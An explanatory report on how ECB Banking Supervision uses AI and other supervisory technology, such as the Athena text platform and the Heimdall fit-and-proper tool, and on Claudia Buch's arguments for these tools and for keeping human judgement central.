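# Claudia Buch on how ECB Banking Supervision uses AI in its own work

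## The tools that Buch took over, and how they work

Claudia Buch is a German economist who chairs the European Central Bank's (ECB) Supervisory Board, which prepares the ECB's decisions about individual banks. The Council of the European Union appointed her on 19 October 2023 to a five-year term that began on 1 January 2024, according to the Bundesbank's *Claudia Buch appointed Chair of the ECB’s Supervisory Board* (2023). Until then she was Vice-President of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. From her predecessor at the ECB, Andrea Enria, she inherited supervisory software that the ECB and national authorities had been building since 2020, some of it using artificial intelligence (AI).

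Buch has talked about what these tools are for and where their use should stop, but most of the published detail on how they work comes from her colleagues, especially Elizabeth McCaul, a Supervisory Board member who presented the programme publicly from 2022 to 2024.

European banking supervision, formally called the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), is the joint system of the ECB and the national supervisors of the participating countries. The system's most significant banks numbered 109 when Buch was appointed, according to Central Banking's *EU council appoints Buch head of ECB’s supervisory board* (2023). Each of them has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff who supervise that one bank and are its main contact. Supervisors do a lot of reading. Every year they assess each bank's risks and risk controls in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), and one cycle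 involves over 5,000 pages of structured text, according to Hakkarainen's *Digitalising banking supervision* (2020).

Suptech, short for supervisory technology, is software that supervisors use in their own work. The definition in the ECB's *Exploring the potential of supervisory technology* (2020) covers cloud computing as well as machine learning, so plenty of suptech involves no AI.

### How the ECB organised the work

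The ECB had a SupTech Hub before it had most of the tools. *Bringing artificial intelligence to banking supervision*, an ECB newsletter article of 13 November 2019, described the hub as already in place. At that stage the hub mainly connected people. Its staff put supervisors in touch with outside experts, helped them learn about new technology and supported colleagues who were developing tools.

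In July 2020, the ECB announced a reorganisation that would make its Directorate General SSM Governance and Operations responsible for innovation as well as for authorisations, which include the checks on new bank directors. The directorate gained a technology and innovation division, according to Banco de España's *Organisational restructuring of ECB supervision*. The hub is therefore older than the division, though both became part of the same effort.

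The plan for that effort was the SSM Digitalisation Blueprint of 2020. Staff across the system proposed more than 120 uses for new technology. The ECB identified 42 promising proposals and chose 24 to pursue, judging them by business value and ease of implementation, as McCaul's slides show (*The SSM Digitalisation Blueprint*, 2023).

The ECB called its working method "hub and spoke". In *The impact of suptech on European banking supervision*, McCaul (2022) explained that the hub looks for needs that several authorities share, while the spokes are the departments that will use a tool and help lead its development. Mixed teams of supervisors and IT specialists from the ECB and the national authorities build the tools. National experts join remotely on secondments of six to twelve months, according to Vero (2024) in *The use of AI technology for banking supervision*. The pairing of supervisors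 and IT specialists has lasted, as the programme of the ECB's *Supervision Innovators Conference 2026* (2026) lists a joint presentation of Athena, the ECB's text analysis tool, by the Technology & Innovation Division and the Supervisory IT Services Division.

### What was running when Buch arrived

Six months before Buch took office, McCaul counted 14 tools in use. They included all eight tools in the table below except Delphi, which came later.

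| Tool | Input | Output | Main users | AI component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | News, supervisory assessments, bank documents | Translated, labelled, searchable text | Supervisors in all areas | Language processing; large language models later |
| Heimdall | Questionnaires on candidates for bank posts | English text with possible problems flagged | Fit and proper experts | Machine reading and translation |
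| Agora | Supervisory, statistical and commercial data | Combined datasets | Supervisors and analysts | None at first |
| Virtual Lab | Code and project files | Shared code and prototypes | Supervisors and data scientists | Hosts AI that staff build |
| Navi | Data on ownership and other links | Network diagrams | Supervisors assessing mergers, owners or contagion | Mainly graph algorithms |
| Gabi | Data series and a variable to explain | Regression models | Analysts | Automated statistical modelling |
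| Medusa | Reports on banks' internal models | Drafting help and consistency checks | Model inspectors | Text checking |
| Delphi | Market indicators and news | A dashboard of risks by bank | Supervisors monitoring markets | Language processing |

Supervisors also use a larger set of ordinary software tools that do not need AI. Banks submit applications through the IMAS portal, a secure website with online forms, and send data through CASPER, a platform that checks the figures for errors on arrival. The ECB and national authorities also run more than a hundred software robots, programs that carry out repetitive tasks. One robot helps calculate Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital that supervisors advise a bank to hold (Hoppe, 2025, *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*).

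Some tools are only partly AI. OSICredit, in use since 2020, is mostly ordinary workflow software that automates the steps of inspecting a bank's loans, but it has a machine learning function that picks out individual loan files worth examining.

### Athena, from scanned page to answer

If a bank sends an inspection team several hundred files, some of them scans, in a language that half the team cannot read, optical character recognition turns the scanned pages into searchable text. Automatic translation then produces an English version. Both functions were live when the ECB published its newsletter article *Suptech* (2023), less than two months before Buch's term began. Athena's search engine, which covers millions of articles, supervisory assessments and bank documents, was also live by then.

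A plain keyword search over so much material would return too many results, so Athena also labels the text. It relies on natural language processing, a set of methods that computers use to search, classify, translate or summarise text. Moufakkir (2023) listed the main functions in *Careful embrace*. Topic classification assigns a passage to a subject such as credit risk, sentiment analysis estimates whether its tone is positive or negative, and entity recognition finds the names of banks. A supervisor can use these labels to find what colleagues have written about one kind of risk at one bank over several years, then compare it with other banks.

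The labels depend on human work. ECB staff explained in Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2023) that data scientists had collected examples already labelled by risk topic and used them to adapt the models to supervisory language. A supervisor who opens the original text and finds a wrong label can give feedback, which goes into later training. The data analytics company Squirro helped develop the platform.

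In November 2023, Athena could not yet generate text. The ECB planned to add summaries and question answering using large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text. These functions arrived in stages during Buch's term. McCaul (2024) reported in *From data to decisions* that by February 2024 the ECB had chatbot functions for questions about supervisory rules and methods. In September 2024, McCaul (2024) said in *The future of European banking supervision* that the ECB had "been working on" AthenaGPT, an addition to Athena for querying several supervisory sources at once. Hoppe reported that by May 2025 users could query documents in Athena itself.

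Hoppe says an inspector selects the documents, enters a list of questions and receives written answers with the exact sources. The tool probably uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method Vero had named six months earlier. Software first searches the documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the language model with the question, and the model composes an answer from them. The models run in an environment that the ECB controls, and according to Vero's slides, ECB data may not be used to train outside models.

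Source references make an answer much easier to check, but they help less with omissions. If the search step misses a paragraph that matters, nothing in the answer will point to it.

In its annual report for 2025, the ECB (2026) wrote that Athena had been upgraded with large language models and announced a range of AI assistants. The assistants for data queries and document reviews were available by March 2026, and others were still in development. The ECB put both Athena and the assistants on the demonstration programme in September 2026, describing the assistants as "purpose-built agents for every supervisory task". That description comes from a conference programme, so the annual report is the better guide to what supervisors could use.

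### Heimdall and the appointment of a director

Heimdall is used only for fit and proper assessments, in which supervisors check whether a person is suitable to sit on a bank's board or hold a key post. The ECB was notified of 2,967 such cases in 2019, according to Hakkarainen, and staff at some national authorities spent dozens of working hours scanning and uploading the paperwork. Fit and proper cases still made up 48.8% of the ECB's 2,549 supervisory decisions in 2025.

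Heimdall, named after the sentinel of Norse myth, has been in use since June 2022. McCaul announced the launch that July, according to Reuters' *Norse god Heimdall joins ECB* (2022). By Hoppe's account, it became widely used only in late 2023, so most of its users had only just started working with it when Buch took over.

In a hypothetical case, a Spanish bank wants to appoint Marta Ruiz, a former insurance executive, to its board. The bank fills in a questionnaire about her in Spanish and submits it through the IMAS portal. So far, the process uses only ordinary software. Heimdall then extracts the answers, translates them into English and compares them with a set of evaluation criteria. One answer discloses that Ruiz has a large business loan from the same bank, and Heimdall flags this as a possible problem.

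The tool's part in judging Ruiz ends here. Experts at the ECB and the Spanish authority look at the same file and decide whether the loan creates a real conflict of interest. They can search past assessments in Heimdall and compare banks statistically. They might conclude that the loan is harmless, or that Ruiz can take the seat if she stays out of certain votes. The bank then sees the outcome, and any conditions it has to meet, in the IMAS portal.

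People also make the formal decisions. In 2025, across all types of case, ECB heads of work units adopted 1,395 decisions under delegated powers. The Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body, adopted the other 1,154 based on drafts from the board that Buch chairs.

ECB descriptions of Heimdall's role have varied in strength. The ECB's *Scaling up suptech* (2022) credits the tool with "delivering a first-round assessment". Machado (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, was more careful, saying that "Heimdall does not decide." The two statements are compatible, but as the earlier one suggests, a flag has consequences. A fit and proper supervisor quoted in McCaul's slides valued the tool because it helped to "identify and prioritise more complex" assessments. If flags influence which candidates get the most scrutiny, a problem that the criteria miss may get less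 scrutiny, even when a person decides every case.

### Agora and the Virtual Lab

Agora does for numbers roughly what Athena does for text. It is a data lake, a single store for banks' regulatory reports, statistics and figures from commercial providers, which used to sit in separate systems. Supervisors can join these datasets without copying them between systems, and existing access rights still apply. The store itself is ordinary data infrastructure. At least a basic version was live in 2022.

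Getting data out of Agora took some programming. In February 2024, McCaul described early trials in which generative AI (AI that produces new text or code) turned a question in plain language into a script. A supervisor might type "Which banks had a bad-loan ratio above 5% last quarter?" and the model would write the matching query in SQL, the standard language for databases, which the database would run to return the list.

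Accounts differ on when this became available. McCaul said in September 2024 that the ECB was testing it. Hoppe wrote in May 2025 that users could already "chat" with their data, yet in October Machado said the feature was still to come "soon". The ECB then listed an assistant for data queries as available in March 2026. A limited release in 2025 followed by a wider one would fit all of these statements, though none of the speakers said this happened. With this kind of tool, someone who can't read SQL can't easily tell whether the model has written the right query, because a wrong one still returns a number.

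The Virtual Lab is a shared cloud space where staff from the ECB and the national authorities store code, run heavy computations and work on joint projects. The ECB was still building it in February 2021 (*Digital transformation of supervision picks up pace*, 2021), and it went live at the end of that year. Joint Supervisory Teams also use its chat function because their members work at different institutions. Teams build and test AI prototypes in the lab, though the lab itself is more a workspace than an AI tool. According to Machado, each prototype must pass an internal operational risk assessment before the ECB permits it.

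### Navi and Gabi

Navi turns data about who owns whom, or who has lent to whom, into an interactive network diagram in which institutions are points and their relationships are lines. When one bank applies to buy another, a supervisor can filter the diagram to show only owners with stakes above a certain percentage, then follow a particular chain of holdings. If an investment fund gets into trouble, the same kind of diagram shows which supervised banks are exposed to it. Hoppe adds that users can run algorithms on the network to look for hidden patterns or anomalies, which is the closest Navi comes to AI in the published descriptions. A basic version was live by 2022. The ECB reported that in 2025 supervisors were using Navi to study how geopolitical shocks might spread between institutions.

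Gabi produces regression models in bulk. A regression is a formula that relates an outcome to other variables, for example:

bad-loan ratio = a + b × unemployment + c × interest rate

The computer estimates a, b and c from past data. An analyst working by hand will try a few combinations of variables, but there are 1,140 ways to choose three variables from twenty candidates. Gabi generates large numbers of such models for a variable that the user picks and offers the best linear ones. A well-known weakness of this method is that a few formulas in a thousand will fit the past by luck. McCaul noted that people still check the models. Gabi was live in June 2023, and Vero's slides of November 2024 still listed it among the delivered tools. Neither Hoppe's nor Machado's 2025 overview includes it.

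### Medusa and Delphi

Many large banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and inspectors write reports on whether those models are sound. In 2023 and early 2024, Medusa helped inspectors draft these reports and check them for consistency. By October 2025, Machado was describing Medusa as a broader tool, with search, reports and statistics, for everyone who works on supervisory findings and on the measures that banks must take in response.

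It is unclear how much AI Medusa contained at any one time. McCaul called it an "AI application" in slides from 2023, but in September 2024 spoke of AI in "the AFM Medusa project" as a plan. The original tool probably had some automated text checking, and the newer project was probably meant to add generative AI to suggest wording and compare findings across banks.

Delphi combines market indicators for each bank with news processed by natural language methods on one web-based dashboard. It is meant to help supervisors notice quickly when a bank's market indicators or press coverage worsen. Its status is the least clear of the eight tools. A footnote in Elderson (2024), *Embedding a strong data culture in supervision*, describes Delphi as already in use in July 2024, but the ECB newsletter it cites covers Athena and Heimdall, not Delphi. McCaul said two months later that the ECB had been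 working on it. In May 2025 Hoppe still listed Delphi among tools in development and social media alerts as a future feature, although the same article describes supervisors using Delphi to monitor banks. By that October, Machado spoke of social media information as part of the tool. Some supervisors were evidently using an early version well before the ECB considered it finished.

### The technology strategy for 2024 to 2028

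The blueprint was a three-year plan that ran to the end of 2023, an ECB official explained in Central Banking's *Digital transformation award*. Buch therefore started just as one programme ended and the next began. The ECB had announced the next programme in November 2023, under Enria, and McCaul described it in full on 18 September 2024.

The new strategy relies on people and technology. On the people side, national authorities can become "suptech centres" that develop tools for the whole system, and trained colleagues help others use them. On the technology side, it covers shared core IT systems, better risk analysis, and automation with AI. McCaul said explicitly that supervisors would keep reviewing the work and making the final decisions.

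The SSM Cockpit is the most visible part for individual supervisors. It is a single screen that gives them access to the various tools, data and alerts, with AI-assisted search. It is part of Olympus, a project to connect the IT systems of the ECB and the national authorities by 2030. The ECB was planning the Cockpit in September 2024, and Machado said in October 2025 that the ECB was building it. The ECB scheduled a demonstration for 24 September 2026.

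## Buch's case for the tools in 2024 and 2025

Buch argues for these tools mainly because they could save supervisors time. On 28 May 2024, she announced a reform of the SREP in a blog post. Buch (2024) wrote in *Reforming the SREP* that supervisors had to rethink which tasks came first, because understanding new risks and making banks fix their weaknesses takes time. As part of the reform, the ECB would explore whether generative AI and large language models could help supervisors with routine tasks, "leaving more room for their supervisory judgement".

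Two weeks later, she described the risks in more detail at a Bundesbank symposium in Frankfurt. Buch (2024) said in *Evolving risks* that reported cyber incidents at European banks had doubled from 2022 to 2023. Many other risks were so new to banks that past data gave little guidance, a problem Buch calls the "risk assessment paradox". Because supervisors can't extrapolate from past data, they have to build scenarios and study banks one by one, which is slow.

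The ECB can't add staff whenever a new risk appears. Supervisors have to do the extra work "within fixed resource envelopes", Buch (2025) said in *Evidence-based supervision*, a speech to the ECB's banking supervision research conference on 9 December 2025. She therefore wants the hours for analysis to come out of routine work.

Her most concrete example involves banks' internal risk models. The ECB makes about 100 decisions a year on new models and major model changes, nearly all at a bank's request. In their blog post *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025), Buch and Sharon Donnery, a fellow member of the Supervisory Board, write that these requests use up almost all the staff time available for model investigations. That leaves supervisors very little time to look into a model that worries them but that no bank has asked them to review.

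The remedy in this case is mostly a change of procedure. Banks may put some model changes into use earlier, under safeguards, and supervisors spend less time on simpler changes. In July 2026, Donnery and Amis (2026) reported in a later post, also titled *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*, that more than 90% of on-site model investigations were primarily responses to banks' requests. The new approach to approvals was due to start that October.

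### Where the tools fit in the reforms

Banks had complained that the SREP was cumbersome and too concerned with ticking boxes, according to BusinessLive's *ECB streamlines to focus on lapses of eurozone banks* (2024). A panel of outside experts also recommended changes in 2023. The Supervisory Board's reform has six goals: more focused risk assessments, better coordination, fuller use of legal powers, clearer communication, more stable methods, and better use of IT and analytics. The ECB began phasing in the reform in late 2024 and planned to finish with the 2026 cycle.

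The AI tools belong to the sixth goal. At the Bundesbank symposium, Buch gave two examples, Heimdall and Athena. She said Heimdall improves the quality of fit and proper assessments because supervisors have less manual work and can concentrate on complex cases. This is plausible, but she gave no measurements to support it.

The symposium speech is also the main evidence of what Buch herself thinks of Heimdall, because she did not name Heimdall in either of her main 2025 speeches on supervisory infrastructure. The stronger claims about the tool come from the ECB. Hoppe, for instance, wrote that Heimdall had ensured consistent decisions. In their December 2025 post, Buch and Donnery credited faster fit and proper assessments to "digital tools and a streamlined decision-making procedure", again without naming Heimdall.

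Some of the reform's other goals save time without any new software, so AI does not account for all the time saved. Supervisory teams no longer have to examine every risk at every bank with the same intensity each year, and the ECB can update a bank's SREP decision every two years if the bank's risks have not changed much.

In 2025 the ECB and the national authorities extended the same aims to most of their other work, in a project called "Next-level supervision". The project covers decision-making, internal models, stress tests, capital decisions, reporting and on-site inspections, and the ECB says it is increasing its use of suptech in all six.

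Share buybacks are one example. When a bank buys back its own shares, its capital falls, so it needs the ECB's permission. Under the fast-track process planned for early 2026, the bank fills in a standard form with built-in data checks. Supervisors can then extract the key figures automatically and check whether the case qualifies. IT tools generate a draft decision, which the Joint Supervisory Team reviews before anyone signs it, according to the ECB's report *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025). Larger or riskier buybacks still get a full review.

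None of these steps obviously needs AI. In the report's discussion of digitalisation, the ECB names three systems: IMAS, the new SSM Portal for banks, and Atlas, which handles internal decision-making. All three are mainly workflow software. Elsewhere in the report, the ECB says it is exploring generative AI to shorten decision-making and improve assessments. When Buch says that "digital and suptech tools" free up capacity across the reforms, much of what she describes is probably ordinary automation.

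### Evidence-based supervision

Buch also wants the tools to help supervisors find out whether their work is effective. Buch, who spent many years as a banking researcher, made an early version of this argument to other researchers on 11 June 2024. In *Current challenges in supervision* (Buch, 2024), she said that supervisors need good data to evaluate their own measures, and she called the suptech strategy central to providing it.

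She developed the idea on 10 September 2025 at the Innovation Summit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In *Financial stability, supervision and regulation*, Buch (2025) described a cycle for making financial policy. Authorities set an objective, choose measurable indicators, design measures and estimate their likely impact, and later check their actual impact.

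In December she applied the cycle to supervision. The ECB's objective, set by law, is to keep banks safe and sound. The indicators cover capital, liquidity, the viability of a bank's business model and the quality of its governance. The measures range from informal persuasion to legally binding decisions. Supervisors then evaluate the results, including unintended ones, and use what they learn in the next round.

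If the ECB orders a bank to improve its slow and unreliable risk reports and they are better a year later, supervisors would need comparable data on that bank and on similar banks that received no such order to know whether the order made the difference. Buch admitted that this is hard, calling the cycle "highly stylised" and saying that supervisors can't evaluate everything they do or measure every aspect of a bank's soundness.

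In September Buch complained that much of what such work requires is missing or hard to get: authorities usually can't share detailed data with each other, collections of models are rare, much official analysis stays inside the institution that produced it, and academic research often doesn't address the questions policymakers need answered. She proposes an infrastructure with five parts.

| Part | What it provides | The ECB's tool or example |
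|---|---|---|
| Evaluation frameworks | Agreed methods for judging rules and supervision | No software tool; a "second line of defence" function compares supervisory actions across banks |
| Repositories | Collections of studies, methods and code | Athena and the Virtual Lab |
| Data centres | Well-documented data with clear access rights | Agora |
| Innovation | New models and analytical methods | Navi and Gabi |
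| Dialogue | Regular exchange with researchers | No software tool; conferences and visiting doctoral researchers |

Two of the five parts have no software tool. One is evaluation, which would show whether supervisors' measures had worked. Buch's main model for it is a framework that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, introduced in 2017. The board first looks for reforms that may have unwanted side effects, then studies them with methods ranging from simple description to statistical tests of cause and effect. It has used the framework to study, for example, how reforms after the financial crisis affected lending to small firms. Athena or Agora could supply material for such a study, but people would still have to design the comparison.

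The table shows that Buch named Gabi in both speeches, so the ECB had probably not dropped it, even though two ECB overviews in 2025 don't mention it. In September she said that it lets supervisors run stress tests on a large set of models, and in December she added that such tools help test how robust an assessment is. If hundreds of reasonable models point to the same weakness at a bank, the finding doesn't depend on one analyst's choice of formula.

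### Using AI to sort studies

Buch's most detailed proposal for AI concerns research papers. The many studies of how financial rules affect banks and the economy use different methods and are hard to compare. The BIS maintains a repository for comparing them, the Financial Regulation Assessment: Meta Exercise (FRAME). Buch said it contained 83 studies with 139 numerical estimates from 15 countries. FRAME classifies them along 18 dimensions, including country, period, type of bank and regulatory ratio.

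Having studies in this form lets researchers combine the results in a meta-analysis. One meta-analysis based on FRAME found that, on average, a capital ratio one percentage point higher goes with loan growth about 0.4 percentage points higher. The results varied a lot between studies, partly because of timing. Stricter requirements may hold back lending while banks are still building up capital, but better-capitalised banks lend more in the long run.

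Building a repository like this by hand takes a lot of work, and FRAME may be an example. Buch gave its size as a current figure but cited a BIS article from March 2019, so either the count was more than six years old or the repository had barely grown.

Buch suggested using natural language processing and machine learning to find relevant studies, classify them, and extract and group their findings and methods. A chatbot running on a large language model would then let people ask questions about the collection. Her example was a question about the literature on countercyclical capital buffers, the extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. She also mentioned that Semantic Scholar and Connected Papers, two existing tools for navigating research, could be integrated.

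The AI could easily misclassify studies. One study might find less lending in the two years after a capital increase, while another finds more lending a decade later, and both could be correct. If the software files both under "effect of capital on lending" and misses the difference in timing, the average could come out near zero and mislead everyone who asks the chatbot. Buch compared repositories to the Cochrane reviews in medicine and warned more generally that people who don't separate cause from effect can draw the wrong conclusions, but she didn't propose a way to check the AI's classifications.

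In both speeches Buch proposed using AI to expand FRAME, but she gave no example of the BIS or the ECB doing so. In December she said the natural next step would be to extend the repository to other policy questions, including what makes banks efficient and competitive.

### Confidential data

Supervisors hold information that could move markets or damage a bank if it leaked. Buch said at the BIS summit that the ECB runs its AI tools internally, which ensures that confidential information is protected. Internal use addresses the risk that a supervisor pastes a bank's documents into a public chatbot, but the ECB also needs access controls to determine who inside the system may see what. In December, Buch said that clear rules on access rights and data protection were essential.

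She was more open to sharing the tools themselves. She said the ECB would be willing to share the results of its work on Athena with other authorities. After quality checks, it could also give outsiders access to databases that contain only public information, such as regulations.

For research on confidential data, Buch prefers to share the code and the results and leave the data where they are. The International Banking Research Network, a group of central banks and international institutions, has worked this way since 2012. Each member runs the same analysis on its own confidential data, and the network compares the results across countries. Buch co-wrote a paper in 2014 on what the network had learned about how liquidity shocks spread through international banks. The Virtual Lab could support similar work. Separately, the ECB has started a pilot project that gives outside researchers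 controlled access to anonymised data on individual banks.

### Was Athena finished?

Buch's September speech can leave readers unsure whether Athena was already in use. She said supervisors were using it to find information in their daily work. But a few paragraphs later, she said the ECB was developing "the Athena database" to bring together regulations, guidelines and supervisory methods, and was testing these tools for internal use.

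The simplest explanation is that the ECB was extending a tool that was already live. This explanation fits September well. Buch had described Athena as a working platform in June 2024, and she cited Hoppe's article for her statement about daily use. The language model upgrade that the ECB reported for 2025 also fits, and the database of rules and methods was probably another addition.

The explanation fits Buch's December remarks less well. She said that the ECB was developing Athena for textual analysis and translation, but both functions had been live since 2023. She also said that the ECB was "setting up" a virtual lab, although the Virtual Lab had been running for about four years and she had told the BIS summit that it already existed. Her December wording was probably just loose, and it isn't good evidence that either tool was unfinished.

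### Why Buch rejects lighter supervision

Buch has argued from the start that supervisors should not do less just because they can do the same work in less time. In May 2024 she wrote that the new SREP would not mean less supervision or a "light touch" approach. In June she said supervision would become more intrusive, because the ECB would move faster to tougher measures when banks failed to fix problems.

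By December 2025, political pressure for looser rules and supervision had increased, with some people arguing that this would help the economy grow. Buch responded more forcefully than before, saying she was "strongly convinced" that deregulation and "de-supervision" were the wrong paths because they would weaken banks' resilience when it was most needed. She thought the time saved should be spent on the most important risks.

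Buch accepts part of the critics' case. In *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, Buch (2026) told the European Parliament that reforms were needed to reduce undue complexity and remove frictions that could impede growth. She disagrees with the critics about what should happen to the capacity this frees.

The research Buch cites offers stronger evidence against deregulation than against reducing supervision. FRAME covers capital and liquidity rules and reforms for too-big-to-fail banks, so it can't show how much supervision a bank needs. The studies she cited in June 2024 are more relevant to that question. One linked more hours of supervisory attention to better asset quality and less volatility, with no loss of growth or profitability. Others found that on-site inspections make banks more cautious, but only if they happen often enough. If these findings hold for the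 euro area, it is worthwhile to shift supervisors' time from paperwork to risky banks.

It is harder to tell from outside whether the hours saved actually go into more analysis. Buch said in December that the ECB tracks how quickly it issues decisions, how focused its supervision is and how much information it requests from banks. But a supervisor who had become more lenient could also decide faster and ask for less. Indicators of banks' capital, liquidity and governance would be a better test, though Buch acknowledged that they depend on many things besides supervision. Banks pay for European supervision through fees, and Hoppe presented efficient IT partly as a way to contain those costs. Any savings the ECB uses to lower the fees can't also pay for more analysis.

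## Human judgement, the limits of automation and staff skills

Buch wants supervisors to spend the time they save on judgement, and she gives two reasons why software can't take over that work. One is the risk assessment paradox. Buch told researchers on 11 June 2024 that supervisors most need to look ahead when the world is changing, which is also when existing models may be of little use.

Buch distinguished risk from uncertainty. A bank can use its own records to estimate a risk, such as the share of mortgages that will go unpaid. Uncertainty involves things that are hard to quantify or forecast, such as the course of a geopolitical conflict. Even with good records, a credit model fitted to the pandemic years may underestimate the damage from a deep recession without government support, because such support kept credit losses low in the pandemic recession.

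By 9 December 2025, some geopolitical scenarios that had seemed abstract a year earlier had come true, and Buch called the paradox "very real". Trade tensions had caused few credit losses so far, but she saw good reasons to think the full effect was still to come. She did not think the paradox justified less analysis. In 2024 she had said that different models help check whether a finding is robust. She was now more specific, saying that supervisors should use a range of methods, compare the results and apply judgement to draw lessons from them.

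The 2025 stress test, which estimated how much capital banks would lose in an imagined crisis, shows why the results need interpretation. Banks' capital fell less than in the 2023 test, but Buch pointed out that their losses were higher and that higher profits had made up for them. The smaller fall is therefore not by itself evidence of lower risk. For 2026, the ECB planned a test in which each bank would start from a given capital loss and look for geopolitical events that could cause it. This can reveal dangers that a single scenario for all banks leaves out.

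### Many models, one past

Gabi, the ECB's tool for producing regression models in bulk, helps show how much an analyst can learn by comparing results. Suppose an analyst wants to forecast a bank's bad-loan ratio and has 15 candidate variables, such as unemployment and house prices. Each variable can be included or left out, which gives 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible models, excluding the one with no variables. Suppose nearly all of them forecast a ratio below 3% in the next recession.

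The analyst now knows that the forecast doesn't depend much on the choice of variables. But all 32,767 models are built on the same past data. If the pandemic is the only deep recession in that data, every model reflects the government support of that time, and adding more variables of the same kind wouldn't help much. A person has to ask whether governments would step in again and whether the bank still lends to the same kinds of firms. To answer, the analyst needs different evidence, such as loan files or the state of public finances.

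Buch has criticised banks for a similar mistake. Many banks adjust the results of their loan-loss models to cover new risks, and some do this just by lowering their forecast for economic growth. In 2024 she said that a trade disruption might threaten a bank's exporting customers while hardly affecting total economic output. The adjusted model would then still miss most of the risk.

Newer data don't always solve the problem either. In her foreword to the ECB's annual report for 2025, Buch wrote that market indicators of financial stress did not adequately reflect the high level of uncertainty. Delphi, the ECB's risk dashboard, relies partly on market indicators, so it could show few signs of stress at a bank that deserves close attention, although the news items it also covers might give a warning. This is an inference from Buch's remarks, as she did not mention Delphi in this context.

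### The parts of a bank that nobody can measure

Buch's other reason applies even in calm times. Supervisors can't measure every aspect of a bank's soundness exactly, so their qualitative judgement "remains indispensable", she said in December 2025. In governance, for example, a supervisor can count how often a bank's risk committee meets, but can't tell from that count whether any member is willing to contradict the chief executive.

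Buch (2025) argued that weaknesses in governance and business models are often the root cause of a bank's distress. Her *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru and Kelly Shue*, given at an ECB research conference on 18 September 2025, contain her fullest account of how supervisors should use judgement.

In the SREP, supervisors first gather information from the bank's reports. A system then automatically scores the level of risk, and supervisors can adjust that score only within a set range. Buch calls this "constrained judgement".

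The overall score also starts from a formula, an equal-weighted average of the separate elements. On a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst, a bank with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 4 would average 2.5, which partly hides the 4. A supervisor who thinks the problem behind the 4 could make the bank fail can choose a worse overall score.

In a forthcoming ECB study that Buch cited, Bobeică and Oprică found that supervisors often change the automatic overall score and that different supervisors tend to respond similarly to the same signals, such as rising bad loans. Buch took this as evidence that the adjustments reflect shared priorities. This is reassuring, but supervisors can respond alike on average and still disagree about many individual banks, and even when they agree, they can all be wrong.

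### How far American examiners disagree

*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), the paper Buch was discussing, measures disagreement much more directly. It studies the ratings that examiners give American banks. An examiner scores a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then gives it an overall rating on the same scale. An overall rating of 3 or worse brings much stricter supervision.

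The method relies on lead examiners rotating among the banks in a state. The researchers first predicted each rating from figures such as the bank's capital, profits and bad loans. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. If the predicted rating is 2 and the examiner gives a 3, the difference is +1.

One such difference proves little, because the examiner may have noticed a real problem that the figures don't show. But rotation assigns banks to examiners almost at random, so no examiner should keep getting banks with hidden problems. If an examiner is tougher than the figures suggest at bank after bank, the difference probably comes from the examiner.

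The version discussed in Frankfurt covered 14,679 examinations by 2,407 lead examiners between 1998 and 2020, according to slides by another discussant, the economist Rafael Repullo (*Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise*, 2025). The detailed results below come from an earlier version, *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, April 2024), which covered 13,020 examinations.

They estimated that a bank that would otherwise get a 2 has, at each examination, a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1 purely because of who examines it. These figures come from simulations. As direct evidence, Repullo reports that when state and federal agencies examined the same bank at the same time, their ratings differed in 28% of cases.

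Differences between examiners affect banks and their customers. When a bank got a rating one point worse because of a tough examiner, its capital ratio was about 1.8 percentage points higher a year later and its loan growth was almost 10 percentage points lower.

Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners weigh the six scores. Their weights differ, so two examiners can agree on all six scores and still give different overall ratings. On average, management quality counts for 49% of the overall rating, although it is one of the hardest things to assess objectively.

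Examiners' judgement still has some value. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had received a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else, and its examiners gave it a 3 overall. Across the sample, examiners' ratings predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on the banks' figures. But the examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues. When the researchers reduced the weight of management to 29%, the recalculated ratings were slightly better at predicting changes in loan performance, but worse at predicting the bank's next rating. The researchers concluded that moderate limits on discretion would reduce noise without losing useful information.

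Repullo thought the researchers went too far in claiming that greater discretion adds only noise, because the statistical difference behind the claim was marginal. He also argued that nobody can cleanly separate useful impressions from noise, because an examiner's impression of a bank is an imprecise signal.

### Buch's reply

Buch praised the paper and accepted that discretion adds both information and noise. Her main reservation was that the results are averages over more than two decades, including calm years and crises. She wanted to know whether judgement is worth more when uncertainty is high. The risk assessment paradox applies here too, because a scoring rule works only while the relationships behind it stay roughly the same.

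She was also less worried than the researchers about noise. If banks can't predict exactly how strict their supervisor will be, they may lend more carefully, and Buch said this might be good for society. But careful lending can also mean that sound firms don't get loans. Buch left the question open, saying that an answer would need a framework for weighing the overall costs and benefits.

Buch largely agrees with the researchers on policy. She said their proposals fit the ECB's constrained judgement approach, in which supervisors can adjust scores but all use the same method. A directorate independent of day-to-day supervision compares the outcomes that supervisory teams propose for similar banks and looks for outliers. Buch also repeated the paper's suggestion that machine learning could provide a first assessment or find patterns, which would help reduce bias while leaving room for discretion.

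Buch said that as supervisors rely more on AI, they still have to interpret its output, assess the context and adapt to risks that data alone don't capture.

The American evidence only partly supports this position. According to the revised paper's abstract, machine-learning models beat the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce their overall assessments. Neither Buch's comments nor Repullo's slides mention this result, so the researchers may have added it later. They had left such a comparison out of the 2024 version because AI was improving so fast that any result would soon be out of date. If software can already forecast bad loans better than examiners do, the case for human judgement has to depend more on interpreting forecasts, handling new situations and deciding what a bank must do.

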